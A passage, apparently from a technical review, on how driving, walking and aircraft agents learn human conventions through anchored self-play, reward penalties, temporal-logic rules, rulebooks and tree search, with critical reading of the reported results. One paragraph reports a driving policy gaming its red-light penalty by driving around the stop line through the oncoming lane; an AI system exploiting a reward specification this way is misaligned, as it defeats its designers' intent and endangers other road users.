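The anchor most visibly changed the pace. An average drive lasted 38 steps with self-play alone and 64 steps with the anchor. Rewards in training lose 1 per cent of their value with each step of delay, so reaching the destination is worth 0.68 at step 38 but only 0.53 at step 64. Self-play alone therefore favours hurrying. Cars trained this way were on average 13.3 metres ahead of or behind the human driver along the route, but only 2.4 metres to one side. The anchor cut these errors to 5.6 and 1.3 metres. In videos, cars trained with the anchor also kept larger gaps and gave way at junctions.

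The remaining collisions were milder. With self-play alone, 23.3 per cent of at-fault collisions changed the car's speed by more than 15 miles per hour, compared with 2.0 per cent for the spiced policy.

This makes it hard to tell how much the policy learned about conventions from the anchor. A slower car has more time to avoid others, even if its policy has learned nothing about who should go first. A self-play policy with a simple speed penalty would have helped separate the effect of slower driving from that of learned conventions, but the paper does not include one.

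With the anchor, however, cars left the road in 1.4 per cent of scenes, up from 0.6 per cent, possibly because the policy picked up some of the anchor's errors. Total collisions fell by only 0.7 percentage points, half as much as at-fault collisions, so collisions not counted as the agent's fault roughly doubled, from 0.6 to 1.3 per cent.

The test counts a collision as the agent's fault only if the agent was moving towards a vehicle in front of it. A slower car spends longer in the scene, where a replayed car may run into it from behind, so the increase may be an artefact of the test. But a car that brakes where people do not expect it also gets hit from behind, and the test would not count that collision as the agent's fault.

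Training also used human data beyond the 30-minute anchor. The road maps, starting positions and destinations came from up to 50,000 recorded scenes. With the same anchor but only ten scenes, the policy was at fault in 14 per cent of tests. Each simulated car also starts where a real road user was and heads for where that road user ended up, and these positions already show which side of the road people use.

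SMART, the imitation model in the table, predicts traffic one short movement at a time, much as a language model predicts words. The version tested was trained on the whole dataset, with extra training to limit compounding errors. It looked more human than the spiced policy but was at fault more than twice as often. When each drove among copies of itself, SMART collided in 6.1 per cent of cases and the spiced policy in 0.2 per cent, so a model can evidently resemble human drivers on average and still coordinate poorly with the car ahead.

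Cornelisse and colleagues also tested the policies on the 200 scenes in which the car's path crossed other paths most often. The spiced policy was at fault in 2.6 per cent of these tests, SMART in 2.7 per cent and self-play alone in 4.9 per cent. They state that the spiced policy keeps its advantage over both alternatives in these scenes, but its lead over SMART is well within the margin of error. Conventions matter most in these scenes, so the case for spiced self-play over large-scale imitation is weaker than the main results suggest.

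### Weaker, larger and foreign anchors

An earlier experiment with the same amount of human driving data had much worse results. *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning* (Cornelisse and Vinitsky, 2024) used a slower simulator and only 200 training scenes. In unfamiliar scenes, its policy collided 6.4 per cent of the time among copies of itself and 14.7 per cent of the time among replayed human drivers. A policy trained by self-play alone collided 8.9 and 27.3 per cent of the time, respectively.

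So the anchor helped there too, but the policy still collided about seven times as often in replay as the later spiced policy. The two tests differ in several ways, including which car the policy controlled, but both policies used 30 minutes of human data, so most of the improvement probably came from far more self-play in far more places. Cornelisse and Vinitsky also found that cars left the road more often as the anchor's weight increased, because the policy copied some of the anchor's bad actions. That may explain why cars also left the road more often in spiced self-play.

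*SPACeR* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) uses a much larger anchor, a version of SMART trained on Waymo's recordings. The anchor takes the whole scene as input, while each car's policy takes only what is nearby. The penalty is *D*(π ‖ τ), as in Diplomacy. After a billion steps, the policy's realism score was 0.741, compared with 0.710 for self-play alone and 0.716 for Cornelisse and Vinitsky's method. The anchor scored higher, at 0.766, but the policy was about a fiftieth of its size, ran about ten times as fast and had fewer collisions.

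A better anchor made little difference. When Chang and colleagues used a small anchor that scored 0.636, the resulting policy still reached 0.732. They conclude that the anchor works as a loose guide rather than a model to copy.

They also tried replacing the KL penalty with a direct reward for actions to which the anchor assigns high probability. Realism was then 0.69, no better than with the task reward alone, while the penalty raised it to 0.73. This may be because an agent that is rewarded more for likelier actions does best by always choosing the likeliest one. If people keep right 95 per cent of the time, as in the earlier example, the agent would always keep right. That may be harmless on an open road, but it removes the variety in how people drive. The KL penalty preserves that variety because it compares the policy's whole distribution of actions with the anchor's.

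Wang and colleagues adapted a Boston policy to Singapore by running self-play on Singapore's map, with a penalty for dropping actions to which the Boston policy gave high probability. They chose this direction of KL, the same as in spiced self-play, because it allows the policy to change where the new city requires it. The other direction would have heavily penalized the switch to driving on the left, because a policy that has only ever kept right gives almost no probability to keeping left.

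The adapted policies reached their destinations in 87 to 94 per cent of tests, depending on when the researchers stopped training, and scored about 0.76 to 0.77 for realism. Self-play without an anchor scored about 0.65 to 0.70, and recordings of real Singapore drivers scored 0.86. Adding 3,200 recordings from Singapore to the training improved on the adapted policies only modestly.

The anchoring formula suggests that local human data may still be needed, even though this result looks like strong evidence that they hardly are. When two actions are worth the same to the agent, it copies the anchor. In Singapore, keeping right leads to head-on collisions, so the reward outweighs the Boston anchor. But if drivers in the two cities differ over who goes first through a narrow gap, and either order works equally well in self-play, the policy will follow Boston's custom in Singapore. This would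 change the realism score only slightly, because the score averages over all kinds of driving.

### What replayed drivers cannot show

No person drove alongside any of these driving policies, although Cornelisse and colleagues describe their results as evidence of human compatibility. Suppose that, in a human-replay test, a recorded driver waited at a bottleneck for an oncoming car and then set off. If the agent takes that car's place and arrives two seconds late, the replayed driver sets off anyway and may hit it, although a real driver would have waited a little longer. The test also does not penalize an agent for behavior that would confuse real drivers, because a replayed driver never hesitates.

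An agent can also learn to do well in this test without learning to coordinate. Cornelisse and colleagues trained some policies among replayed human drivers rather than copies of themselves. In human replay, these policies were at fault in 0.2 to 0.3 per cent of scenes, fewer than the spiced policy. When they drove with their own copies, the rate rose to between 0.8 and 1.2 per cent. They had apparently become good at avoiding cars that never respond to them.

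Wang and colleagues found, conversely, that their adapted policies reached fewer destinations in human replay than among copies of themselves. They attribute this to conventions that the recorded drivers did not share. For example, a policy may merge in a way that works only if the car behind makes room, which a replayed car cannot do.

Cornelisse and colleagues repeated the 200 difficult scenes with cars that react to traffic by following a simple rule, staying in the middle of their lane and keeping a safe gap to the vehicle ahead. The at-fault rate was 3.8 per cent for self-play alone and 2.8 per cent for the spiced policy, a smaller difference than in replay. These cars do not negotiate as people do, but the result suggests that part of the anchor's advantage in replay comes from coping with traffic that cannot respond.

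Thirty minutes of recordings may also miss a convention. If a situation comes up once an hour on average, it has only about a 39 per cent chance of appearing in half an hour of driving. If it doesn't appear, the policy would follow the convention only by chance or if the anchor generalised correctly from other situations. Few of the test scenes would contain the situation either, so failures there would barely change the average results.

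The Diplomacy tournament shows that an agent anchored to human data can do well with people. But Diplodocus had a large collection of human games to imitate, and the only harm from a misunderstanding in Diplomacy is lost points. Results with simulated people can also overstate the benefit, as they did in Carroll and colleagues' Overcooked experiment. Cornelisse and Vinitsky suggest letting people drive alongside the policies in virtual reality, where they can react to each other without risk of injury.

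## Putting conventions into rewards, rules and words

Engineers who know a convention can specify it directly instead of relying on half an hour of recordings to contain it. They can add a term to the reward, write a formal rule that scores the agent's path, or describe the convention to a language model. In each case, somebody must first notice the convention and then decide how much weight to give it relative to speed and safety.

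### A penalty for passing on the wrong side

Two people who meet in a corridor can pass on either side, as long as both make the same choice. In *Socially Aware Motion Planning with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Everett and colleagues (2017) trained a robot for such meetings. They built on CADRL, an earlier method that rewards simulated agents for reaching their goals quickly without collisions. These agents developed conventions that depended largely on the network's starting values and the random training cases. One version usually passed oncoming agents on the right but also tended to overtake on the right, which mixes two human customs.

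It is hard to specify exactly how people walk around each other, but Chen and colleagues noticed that a breach of custom is easy to specify. Their method, SA-CADRL, uses

reward = task reward − *q* × *I*

where *q* is the size of the penalty and *I* is 1 if another agent is in a penalty zone and 0 otherwise. The zone for passing covers oncoming agents between 1 and 4 metres ahead and up to 2 metres to the robot's right. Anyone there is about to go by on the wrong side, so the robot learns to move right early enough to keep them on its left. Other zones cover crossing and overtaking, and mirroring them all produces a left-handed robot.

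The table shows how strongly the agents preferred the right-hand custom in random two-agent meetings. Extra time is the average delay compared with going straight to the goal.

| Training | Passing | Crossing | Overtaking | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty for side | 90% | 68% | 37% | 0.27 s |
| Left-hand penalty | 2% | 15% | 14% | 0.30 s |
| Right-hand penalty | 98% | 85% | 83% | 0.31 s |

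In perfectly symmetrical meetings, the agents always chose the intended side. In other meetings, an agent may save time by breaking the custom. A fixed penalty discourages this without ruling it out, much like the penalty for altitude crossings in ACAS X. With four agents, the right-hand shares fell to 88, 71 and 70 per cent.

Even this simple choice needed tuning. When the zones were 30 per cent smaller, training took 1,250 episodes instead of 700, and larger zones could prevent it from converging. The researchers also had to mirror some of the training paths, because otherwise a policy could still pass on the wrong side after 2,000 episodes.

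They then sent a robot with the right-handed policy through a busy university building. It made ten trips at walking speed, with about ten people a minute coming within 2 metres, and the safety driver never had to step in. The researchers say the robot generally respected social norms, but they don't report how often it passed on the right, and the pedestrians may have made room for it.

### Rewards for a whole driving style

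A driver follows many more customs than a robot in a corridor. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, by Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), describes GIGAFLOW, a simulator in which a driving policy covered 1.6 billion kilometres in under ten days. Agents earn reward for reaching their goals, avoiding collisions, and staying centred in their lane and aligned with it. They lose reward for running red lights or stop signs and for accelerating too sharply or jerkily. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues call this reward minimalistic, but Cornelisse and colleagues count nine separately tuned terms in it.

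The simulator gives each agent its own random weights for these terms. Some agents drive cautiously, others are likely to run red lights, and a few drive against traffic. An agent observes its own weights but not anyone else's, so it has to cope with drivers whose habits it cannot know in advance. The method resembles fictitious co-play in this respect, but the variety comes from the weights rather than from separate training runs.

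The policy outperformed the best specialised systems on three driving benchmarks. On one of them, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios. The researchers judged only five of these to be both avoidable and the policy's fault. When driving among copies of itself with cautious settings, it averaged 17.5 years of simulated driving between incidents. It also learned to merge in turn where lanes closed, without a reward term for doing so.

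The lane terms help agents learn which side of the road to drive on, a convention that self-play otherwise leaves to chance. An agent rewarded for following the direction of its lane will keep to whichever side the map prescribes, so the designers did not have to specify one. Training used randomly reflected maps, and one of the benchmarks includes both left-hand and right-hand traffic. This approach works only for conventions that a map records.

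Sisask and colleagues based their Tartu policy on this recipe and found that much depends on the details. On one benchmark, their two policies scored 29 and 30 out of 100, against 93 for GIGAFLOW. Their networks were about a tenth of the size and had not trained on the benchmark's maps, so the reward explains only part of the gap. The team also could not be sure how GIGAFLOW had rewarded behaviour at stop lines, because its description seemed inconsistent.

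In one study, a driving policy was penalised for running a red light when its car touched the stop line. The line spanned only the lane entering the junction, and the policy learned to drive around it through the oncoming lane. This accounted for about 16 per cent of the 110 red-light violations the researchers inspected. Most of the others arose because the benchmark defined a violation differently. The researchers suggest adding a penalty for driving through the junction on red.

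No reward term covered pedestrians waiting to cross, and the policy stopped for them in only 39 per cent of tests. When a simulated pedestrian was already crossing, the car stopped in 14 per cent of tests, drove behind the pedestrian in 71 per cent and cut in front in 15 per cent. Driving behind someone avoids a collision and saves time, but the person may not know that the car is going to miss them. A penalty for passing a waiting pedestrian would be fairly easy to write. A penalty for failing to yield at a stop line is harder, and Sisask and colleagues have not found a general way to determine whether a car has yielded. A car may slow down for a bend rather than to yield, or arrive late enough that it never needs to slow down.

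One suggestion is to use human data to teach tacit conventions. When Cornelisse and colleagues trained policies on only 100 scenes, adding an anchor fitted to 30 minutes of human driving cut at-fault collisions in human replay from 29.9 to 18.0 per cent, without anyone stating a norm.

Stating a rule as a penalty also lets a policy trade obedience against other rewards. *On the Impact of the Rules on Autonomous Drive Learning* (2020) rewarded simulated drivers for speed and penalised them for breaking three rules, including one to keep to the right-hand lane when it was free. The drivers gave up some speed to comply, and overall safety improved.

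### Scoring a path against a rule

Some requirements apply to a whole manoeuvre rather than to single moments. Signal temporal logic expresses them with operators such as *G* (something holds at every moment in a period) and *F* (it holds at some moment in the period). Engineers use it for cars, and some researchers use temporal logic to plan flights.

Take an invented rule for the bottleneck: whenever an oncoming car is within 30 metres of the gap, stay at least 2 metres short of it. If *c* is the oncoming car's distance from the gap and *d* is one's own, both in metres, the rule is

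*G* (*c* < 30 → *d* ≥ 2)

from the start of the encounter until the oncoming car enters the gap. A car satisfies it at a given moment if the oncoming car is far enough away or if it is itself far enough back, so its score at that moment is the larger of *c* − 30 and *d* − 2. Because the rule must hold throughout, the score for the whole path is the lowest of these.

| Oncoming car | Car A | A's score | Car B | B's score |
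|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m away | 20 m away | 20 | 20 m away | 20 |
| 35 m away | 10 m away | 8 | 10 m away | 8 |
| 20 m away | 5 m away | 3 | 4 m away | 2 |
| 5 m away | 5 m away | 3 | 1 m away | −1 |

Car A scores 3 because it keeps the rule with 3 metres to spare, and Car B scores −1 because it comes 1 metre too close. A planner can use these scores to compare possible paths, and a designer can turn them into a reward.

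A car that stopped 50 metres back would score very well but never get through the gap. A second rule, written *F* (*d* ≤ 0), could require the car to reach the gap within the next minute. But if the oncoming driver stops just short of the gap and flashes her lights to let the car through, the car cannot follow both rules. The rules would need an exception for drivers who give way, and someone would have to define giving way.

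The way violations are scored can also change which path ranks higher. In *ScenicRules*, Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026) formalised 19 driving objectives, each with a measure of how badly a car violates it. For keeping clear of other vehicles, they considered both the worst single violation and the sum of all violations. Suppose one path comes 1 metre too close at a single step, while another comes 0.3 metres too close at ten steps. The second path scores better on the worst violation (0.3 against 1) but worse on the sum (3 against 1).

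### Ranking rules that conflict

*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019) proposes rulebooks, which are sets of rules ranked by priority. If avoiding a collision ranks above not crossing a double line, a car may cross the line to avoid hitting something. According to *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021), the rules can come from traffic law, local culture or what customers expect. Two rules may have equal priority, or no defined order between them.

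One way to compare two paths is by the most important rule each breaks. *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) describes how to settle ties. If those rules have the same priority, the path with the smaller violation is better. If the violations are also equal, the comparison moves to lower-ranked rules.

*ScenicRules* instead computes an error value by adding the weights of the broken rules. A rule with *m* rules below it has a weight of 2^*m*. In an example with four rules, the top rule has a weight of 8, the next 4, and the two lowest 1 each, so breaking the top rule and one of the lowest gives an error of 9. The top rule's weight exceeds the other three combined, so a path that breaks only the top rule has a higher error than one that breaks all the rest.

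A robotaxi that ranks avoiding collisions first, not crossing the double line second and making progress third would wait behind a stopped van indefinitely, as the 23 Waymos in San Francisco may have done. If progress ranked above the line, it could pull out when the road was clear. Engineers and regulators can inspect a written ranking like this and object to it before the car acts on it, which is much harder with a policy that learned its priorities from recordings. Chang and colleagues describe a Tesla that entered the oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle, apparently putting its passengers' comfort above staying on the correct side.

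According to the 2019 paper, rulebooks let a car adapt to local driving culture without compromising safety, provided the safety rules rank highest. Whether the car stays safe depends on how well those rules describe danger. A car that stops abruptly where other drivers expect it to keep going may cause a crash behind it without breaking any of its own collision rules.

Translating practice into formulas takes expert work, some of which language models can do. In *ScenicRules*, a language model helped turn reports of real collisions into simulated test scenarios. But a model that drafted the bottleneck rule would still need a source for its 30-metre and 2-metre figures, which drivers have never agreed on.

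### Three principles from a crossing game

A broader principle may make such exact figures unnecessary. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human—AI coordination*, looked for such principles in a simple computer game. One player controls a pedestrian and the other a car, and their straight paths cross. Players can only speed up, slow down or hold their speed, and a game lasts about six seconds.

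Each player starts with 50 points and loses about 17 for every second spent changing speed, up to a total of 50. Whoever crosses first gains 50. If they collide, the pedestrian ends with −150 and the car with −100. Both do much better with either order of crossing than with a collision, but each prefers to go first, as at the bottleneck.

The researchers recorded 3,456 games between 96 people. They sorted the games by the players' combined score and drew three principles from the differences between the best and the worst.

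The first is that the outcome should become predictable early. A neural network estimated the probability of each outcome (pedestrian first, car first or collision) throughout a game. The researchers measured uncertainty by entropy:

*h* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

If the probabilities are 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05, the entropy is 0.26 + 0.41 + 0.22, or about 0.88 bits. If they are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the entropy is 1.52 bits, close to the maximum of 1.58. Adding up entropy over time gives each game a total, and 5.27 separated the best games from the others. A game that stayed at 1.52 bits would reach that threshold after 3.5 seconds, and one at 0.88 bits after 6 seconds.

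The second is that one player should be willing to yield when the other is not. For each player, the researchers divided a measure of the other's progress by a measure of the player's own progress and current speed, then took the angle whose tangent is that ratio. The angle runs from 0° for a player who only pushes ahead to 90° for one who only yields. If one player's ratio is 0.5 and the other's is 2, the angles are 27° and 63°, which add up to 90°. If both players push ahead with a ratio of 0.5, the sum is only 53°. In the best games, the sum quickly settled near 90°.

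The third is that players should respect whoever has the advantage. A player who started closer or faster usually went first. When neither had a head start, the car went first more often, apparently because its player had less to lose in a collision.

### Testing the principles on people

Yang and colleagues first tested five language models on 6,924 moments from the recorded games. Each model controlled one player for two seconds while the other followed the recording. Given only a description of the game, three of the models raised the estimated risk of collision above the human level without going first more often. A fourth went first more often but also raised the risk, and GPT-5.4-Mini lowered the risk but yielded too much.

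Asking a model to predict the other player's next move before choosing its own made little difference. Telling it that avoiding a collision mattered more than crossing made it safer but too cautious. Instructions based on the three principles gave the best balance. With these instructions, three models had a lower estimated risk than people and went first about as often.

Language models were too slow to play live, so the researchers trained small, fast networks to copy the decisions that one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, had made under each set of instructions. Twenty-four new participants each played 72 games against these networks without knowing that their opponents were AI. In the table, which is calculated from the reported ratios, the average for human pairs is 100.

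| Instructions behind the network | Combined score | Agent's own score |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the game only | about 37 | about 50 |
| Predict the other player first | 95 | 114 |
| Fear a collision most | 128 | 112 |
| Three principles | 143 | 124 |

The people also did best when they played against the network trained on the three principles, averaging 68 points.

Yang and colleagues trained four more networks to imitate human decisions directly, using either all the games or only the better ones, and then had all the networks play each other. None of the imitators matched the network based on the principles. The one trained only on the best games did worse than those trained on wider selections. They suggest this was because its training games included no recoveries from a bad start. It also had less data than the others.

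The principles also reduced collisions when used as reward terms. By the end of training, a reinforcement learning agent trained with them had an estimated collision probability of about 0.05, compared with 0.15 for one trained on the task reward alone.

In tests that left out one principle at a time, a network playing a copy of itself scored lower when its instructions omitted the advantage principle. Two identical players need some difference between them to settle who goes first, and the advantage principle gave them one.

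### Whether norms have to be made explicit

Yang and colleagues conclude that imitating recorded movements cannot recover the logic of human coordination, so designers need to represent norms explicitly. Their live results are good evidence that explicit principles can help, but the comparisons do not isolate the effect of stating them. The prompt that stated the principles also included running values for entropy and both players' angles, a threshold tuned on human games, and advice on whether to accelerate at the start. The other prompts gave only positions, speeds and arrival times.

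Much of the gain over human pairs may come from avoiding collisions. In a smooth game where one player accelerates for a second, the pair earns about 133 points, while a collision loses them 250 points. One collision in ten games would reduce a pair's average from 133 to 95. With the simple instruction to fear a collision, the combined score was 28 per cent above that of human pairs. With the three principles, it was 12 per cent higher than with that instruction. The researchers also paid the people in the human pairs according to their rank, which gave them a reason to compete, and the combined score does not account for this.

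The reinforcement-learning comparison has a similar problem. The agent with the extra terms also had twice the penalty for collision risk and a reward for the other player's gains. Both agents trained for only 256,000 steps, compared with 20 billion in spiced self-play, so the weak result for the task reward alone is little evidence of what longer training could achieve.

The imitators' failure is also weaker evidence than it seems, because they were small networks trained on one set of recordings, without corrections of the kind DAgger provides. The researchers found the principles by analysing those same recordings, which therefore contained the information. An anchor fitted to human games had also already helped Diplodocus play Diplomacy well with people, though no one had written down any of the game's norms.

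A policy can also score well and still break a convention. The instructions told the car to be more assertive because the pedestrian had more to lose, which suits a game where neither has the right of way. In many countries, however, drivers must give way at a marked crossing. A car that followed the same instructions there might still avoid collisions and save time, because pedestrians would learn to wait, but it would break the law and go against their expectations.

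The first two principles seem more likely to carry over to the road. A driver who makes the outcome clear early and yields when the other pushes ahead can fit in with several local customs without knowing them. The threshold of 5.27 would not carry over, because it depends on the length of the game. An encounter that stayed at 0.88 bits for eight seconds would exceed it, so the agent would treat a fairly clear situation as a deadlock.

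### What a list leaves out

Some exceptions are easy to include. *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road* (2022) describes a system that gives a car the rules that currently apply. Instructions from a police officer override temporary signs, which override permanent signs, which override everyday rules. With that ordering, a robotaxi would obey an officer instead of a green light if it recognised the officer. The ordering would not help with the rolling roadblock unless someone had also recorded what a weaving patrol car means.

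The same paper notes that a car can alarm other road users without breaking a rule, for example by driving at night without headlights where that is permitted. It therefore leaves the final decision to the car, which may do more than the rules require. Knowing the rule may not be enough, since the planners in NormAct followed the norm in less than two-thirds of trials even when the instruction stated it.

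Local variation makes the list of conventions longer. Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2025), in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, built norms into a model that predicts how drivers avoid crashes. The simulated driver expects others to stay in their lanes and give way when they should. The researchers note that such expectations are numerous and depend on culture, so they included only the few that each scenario needed. That is reasonable for three test scenarios, but a robotaxi company would have to include the norms of every city, including customs its engineers had never heard of.

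In their model, when another car breaks a norm, the simulated driver stops assuming that the car will comply and considers a wider range of things it might do next. A robotaxi could use the same approach to stay safe when it meets a custom missing from its list. It would brake for the Pittsburgh left, for instance, but would treat every driver who made one as an exception, however many it had met.

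Conventions also change, but a written rule or reward term stays the same until someone edits it. If drivers in a town gradually began letting uphill traffic go first, a car with the old rule would become less predictable to them while still scoring perfectly against that rule.

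## Planning with learned pilot behaviour at airports without a control tower

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University have developed an aircraft planner for small airports that takes published practices from written rules and unwritten ones from recordings of pilots. The planner also looks several moves ahead, because a policy that only imitates people can drift into situations that the recordings don't cover.

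### How pilots share a runway without a controller

Only about 4 per cent of the nearly 20,000 active airports in the United States have a control tower, according to *Predicting Like A Pilot* (Patrikar, Moon and colleagues, 2021). At the rest, pilots have to avoid each other without a controller's help. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) gives them a rectangular route around the runway, called the traffic pattern. An arriving pilot joins it at a 45-degree angle and flies the downwind leg about 1,000 feet above the ground, parallel to the runway and opposite to the direction of landing. The pilot then turns onto the base leg, and again onto the final leg, which ends at the runway.

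At Pittsburgh-Butler Regional Airport, all these turns are to the left. Right turns would work as well if everybody made them, so this is a convention in Lewis's sense, although it is published. Pilots usually land into the wind, so its direction determines which end of the runway they use. They also announce their position and intentions by radio.

The guidance sets the general shape, direction and altitude of the pattern, but not how far out to fly or exactly when to turn, and nobody enforces it. To make room for another aircraft, a pilot may turn late, turn early or circle once. Federal rules give priority to the lower of two aircraft approaching to land, but its pilot may not use that priority to cut in front of an aircraft already on the final leg. This helps little when two aircraft are at the same height and still several kilometres out, so the pilots have to work out the landing order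 from radio calls and each other's movements.

### What a prediction model learns from 111 days of flights

Patrikar and colleagues placed a receiver at Butler to pick up ADS-B, a signal that aircraft use to broadcast their positions. The receiver also picked up radar-measured positions for aircraft without a transmitter. The resulting dataset, TrajAir, covers 111 days between September 2020 and April 2021 and gives the position of each nearby aircraft every second, along with the wind. The flights form clear loops on both sides of the runway, but the loops vary a good deal.

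The researchers trained a neural network, TrajAirNet, to predict where each aircraft would go over the next two minutes from 11 seconds of data on all the aircraft. Its predictions for the end of the two minutes were off by 1.4 to 1.7 kilometres on average, compared with 4.1 to 4.3 kilometres for a model that assumed constant velocity. These figures count only the best of five predictions, so a typical prediction would be worse.

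Some of the network's predictions reflect how pilots make room for each other. With two aircraft on the downwind leg, it correctly predicted that the one behind would take a longer turn to increase the gap. In another case, it predicted that an aircraft would extend its crosswind leg, the leg before downwind, and fall in behind an arrival. But it failed to predict that an arriving pilot would fly a full circle to make room.

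The network had no access to radio calls, in which pilots may have announced some of these moves. It also learned from a single airport with one runway, and Patrikar and colleagues call its inability to generalise to other airports a major drawback.

### How SoRTS chooses a manoeuvre

In *SoRTS*, Navarro, Patrikar and colleagues (2023) built a planner, Social Robot Tree Search, using a newer predictor trained on the same data. The planner chooses among 252 manoeuvres, each a combination of airspeed, vertical speed and turn held for 20 seconds. Three components guide the choice.

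| Component | Source | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor | Neural network trained on TrajAir | How likely a pilot would be to make each manoeuvre, given how all the aircraft have been moving |
| Reference path | Library of recorded paths that follow the FAA pattern | How well each manoeuvre keeps to the pattern |
| Cost map | Count of how often aircraft in TrajAir flew through each position, by wind direction | A score that is higher where pilots fly more often |

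The planner combines them using Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many continuations and concentrates on the promising ones. It simulates a manoeuvre for its own aircraft, then one for the nearest other aircraft, and so on, discarding any branch that leads to a collision. It then flies the opening manoeuvre it tried most often and repeats the search from the new positions.

In situation *s*, the search tries the manoeuvre *a* with the highest value of

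*U*(*s*, *a*) = *Q*(*s*, *a*) + *c*₁*S*(*s*, *a*) + *c*₂*R*(*s*, *a*)

Here *Q* is the average cost-map score of the positions that followed manoeuvre *a* in the simulations, and *R* is its average score for keeping to the reference path. *S* comes from the predictor:

*S*(*s*, *a*) = *p*(*a*) × √*N*(*s*) / (*N*(*s*, *a*) + 1)

where *p*(*a*) is the predicted probability that a pilot would choose *a*, *N*(*s*) is the number of times the search has visited *s*, and *N*(*s*, *a*) is the number of times it has tried *a* there. *S* falls each time the search tries *a*, which gives other manoeuvres a chance. The researchers set *c*₁ to 2 and *c*₂ to 5.

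Pseudo-code in an earlier version of the paper, *Learned Tree Search for Long-Horizon Social Robot Navigation in Shared Airspace* (Navarro, Patrikar and colleagues, 2023), shows that the search applies the same formula to the other aircraft. The search therefore assumes that the other pilot weighs custom against the published pattern as it does.

### Cutting in or yielding

Navarro and colleagues give the example of two aircraft whose paths merge, as at a motorway junction. If both carry on, they collide, so the search discards that option. The planner's aircraft can speed up and cut in front, or slow down and yield. Both are safe, so the planner cannot choose between them by checking for collisions.

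Suppose, using invented numbers, that the predictor assigns a probability of 0.7 to yielding and 0.2 to cutting in, and that the two manoeuvres have equal values of *Q* and *R*. The search then always tries the one with the larger *p*(*a*) / (*N*(*s*, *a*) + 1). In 50 tries, it chooses yielding about 39 times and cutting in about 11 times, so the aircraft yields without a hand-written rule against cutting in.

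Suppose that cutting in keeps the aircraft closer to the reference path and so raises *R* for that move by 0.1. This adds a constant 0.5 to the move's *U*, while the predictor's influence fades as the number of tries grows. After 50 tries, only about 16 have gone to yielding, and the aircraft cuts in. The aircraft can therefore break a custom that most pilots follow because doing so keeps it slightly closer to the published pattern. The outcome depends on *c*₁ and *c*₂, which the researchers chose by experiment.

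### Landing alongside 26 pilots

Navarro and colleagues tested SoRTS with 26 FAA-certified pilots, who had an average of 986 flight hours. Each pilot made three landings in a flight simulator while a second aircraft headed for the same runway. In random order, a human pilot, SoRTS, or a version of SoRTS without the search controlled the second aircraft. The version without the search picked the manoeuvre with the highest weighted average of the predictor's probability (70 per cent) and the reference path's (30 per cent). Both aircraft started at the same altitude and distance from the runway, so neither had an obvious claim to land first.

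After each landing, the pilots rated the other aircraft on five-point scales. The efficiency score averages their ratings for smoothness and for following FAA guidance, and the safety score averages those for comfort and predictability.

| Measure | SoRTS compared with the human pilot | SoRTS compared with the version without search |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency score | No significant difference | Higher |
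| Safety score | No significant difference | Higher |
| Distance from the reference path | Greater | Smaller |
| Time spent too close to the other aircraft | No significant difference | No significant difference |

The pilots had a clearly better impression of SoRTS, which looks ahead, than of the version without search. In one test, when the participant strayed from the standard pattern, the version without search flew erratically and crossed the runway twice, while SoRTS completed its landing.

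Navarro and colleagues conclude that SoRTS performs comparably to a competent human pilot, but their evidence is too weak to establish this. With 26 participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference between the two. The safety score also leaves out the pilots' ratings of collision risk, because the researchers built it from the two safety ratings that correlated most strongly with trust. The score is therefore better evidence that pilots felt at ease with SoRTS than that flying near it was safe.

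The earlier version of the paper also reports that 18 of the 26 pilots thought SoRTS was human. Only 12 thought the real human pilot was human, and 12 thought the version without search was. Pilots who found SoRTS more predictable were more likely to think it was human. Judging by these answers, seeming human is a poor test of whether an aircraft flies as pilots expect.

The planner also had advantages it would lack in real traffic. It received the exact position and intended destination of every aircraft, and all of them were landing on the same runway. A real pilot may misstate a position, change plans or say nothing.

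To test busier traffic, the researchers had up to five copies of the planner land together. They counted an aircraft as a failure if it came within 200 metres of another, left its route or ran out of time.

| Number of aircraft | Successful with search | Successful without search | Too close with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 92.5% | 88.0% | 4.0% |
| 3 | 86.3% | 74.7% | 12.7% |
| 4 | 86.0% | 74.0% | 13.0% |
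| 5 | 81.8% | 69.4% | 16.4% |

The search helped more when there were more aircraft, but one in six SoRTS aircraft came within 200 metres of another, which is far too many for real flights. The planner simulates only the nearest aircraft's responses, which may explain part of the decline. As in other self-play tests, none of the aircraft had an unfamiliar partner.

### Writing the pattern as a formula

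An earlier planner from the same group states the traffic pattern as a rule instead of using a reference path. Aloor, Patrikar and colleagues (2022), in *Follow The Rules*, wrote the landing rule in signal temporal logic, with the same operators as the earlier bottleneck rule:

*F* (downwind and *F* (base and *F* *G* final))

The rule, written as a formula, requires the aircraft to enter the downwind area, then the base area, and then the final area, where it must stay. The search scores how well each simulated path satisfies the formula and adds the average score, multiplied by a weight, to the value of each manoeuvre. An engineer can therefore change the rule without retraining the policy that imitates pilots.

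The researchers tested two such policies on 100 pairs of starting points and destinations. One used behavioural cloning. The other, GoalGAIL, also received the destination and trained against a second network whose task was to distinguish GoalGAIL's flights from those of real pilots. The table shows the published success rates, averaged over four directions.

| Policy | Formula in the search | Successful take-offs | Successful landings |
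|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | No | 20% | 13% |
| Behavioural cloning | Yes | 83% | 20% |
| GoalGAIL | No | 3% | 20% |
| GoalGAIL | Yes | 95% | 58% |

The largest gains came in take-offs, where the formula requires only that the aircraft eventually reach its destination. Much of the improvement therefore came from giving the search a destination rather than from encoding traffic rules. Landings are the better test of the pattern, and there the formula helped GoalGAIL a great deal but behavioural cloning only a little. Aloor and colleagues also note that the formula guides the search but does not guarantee that the aircraft will obey it.

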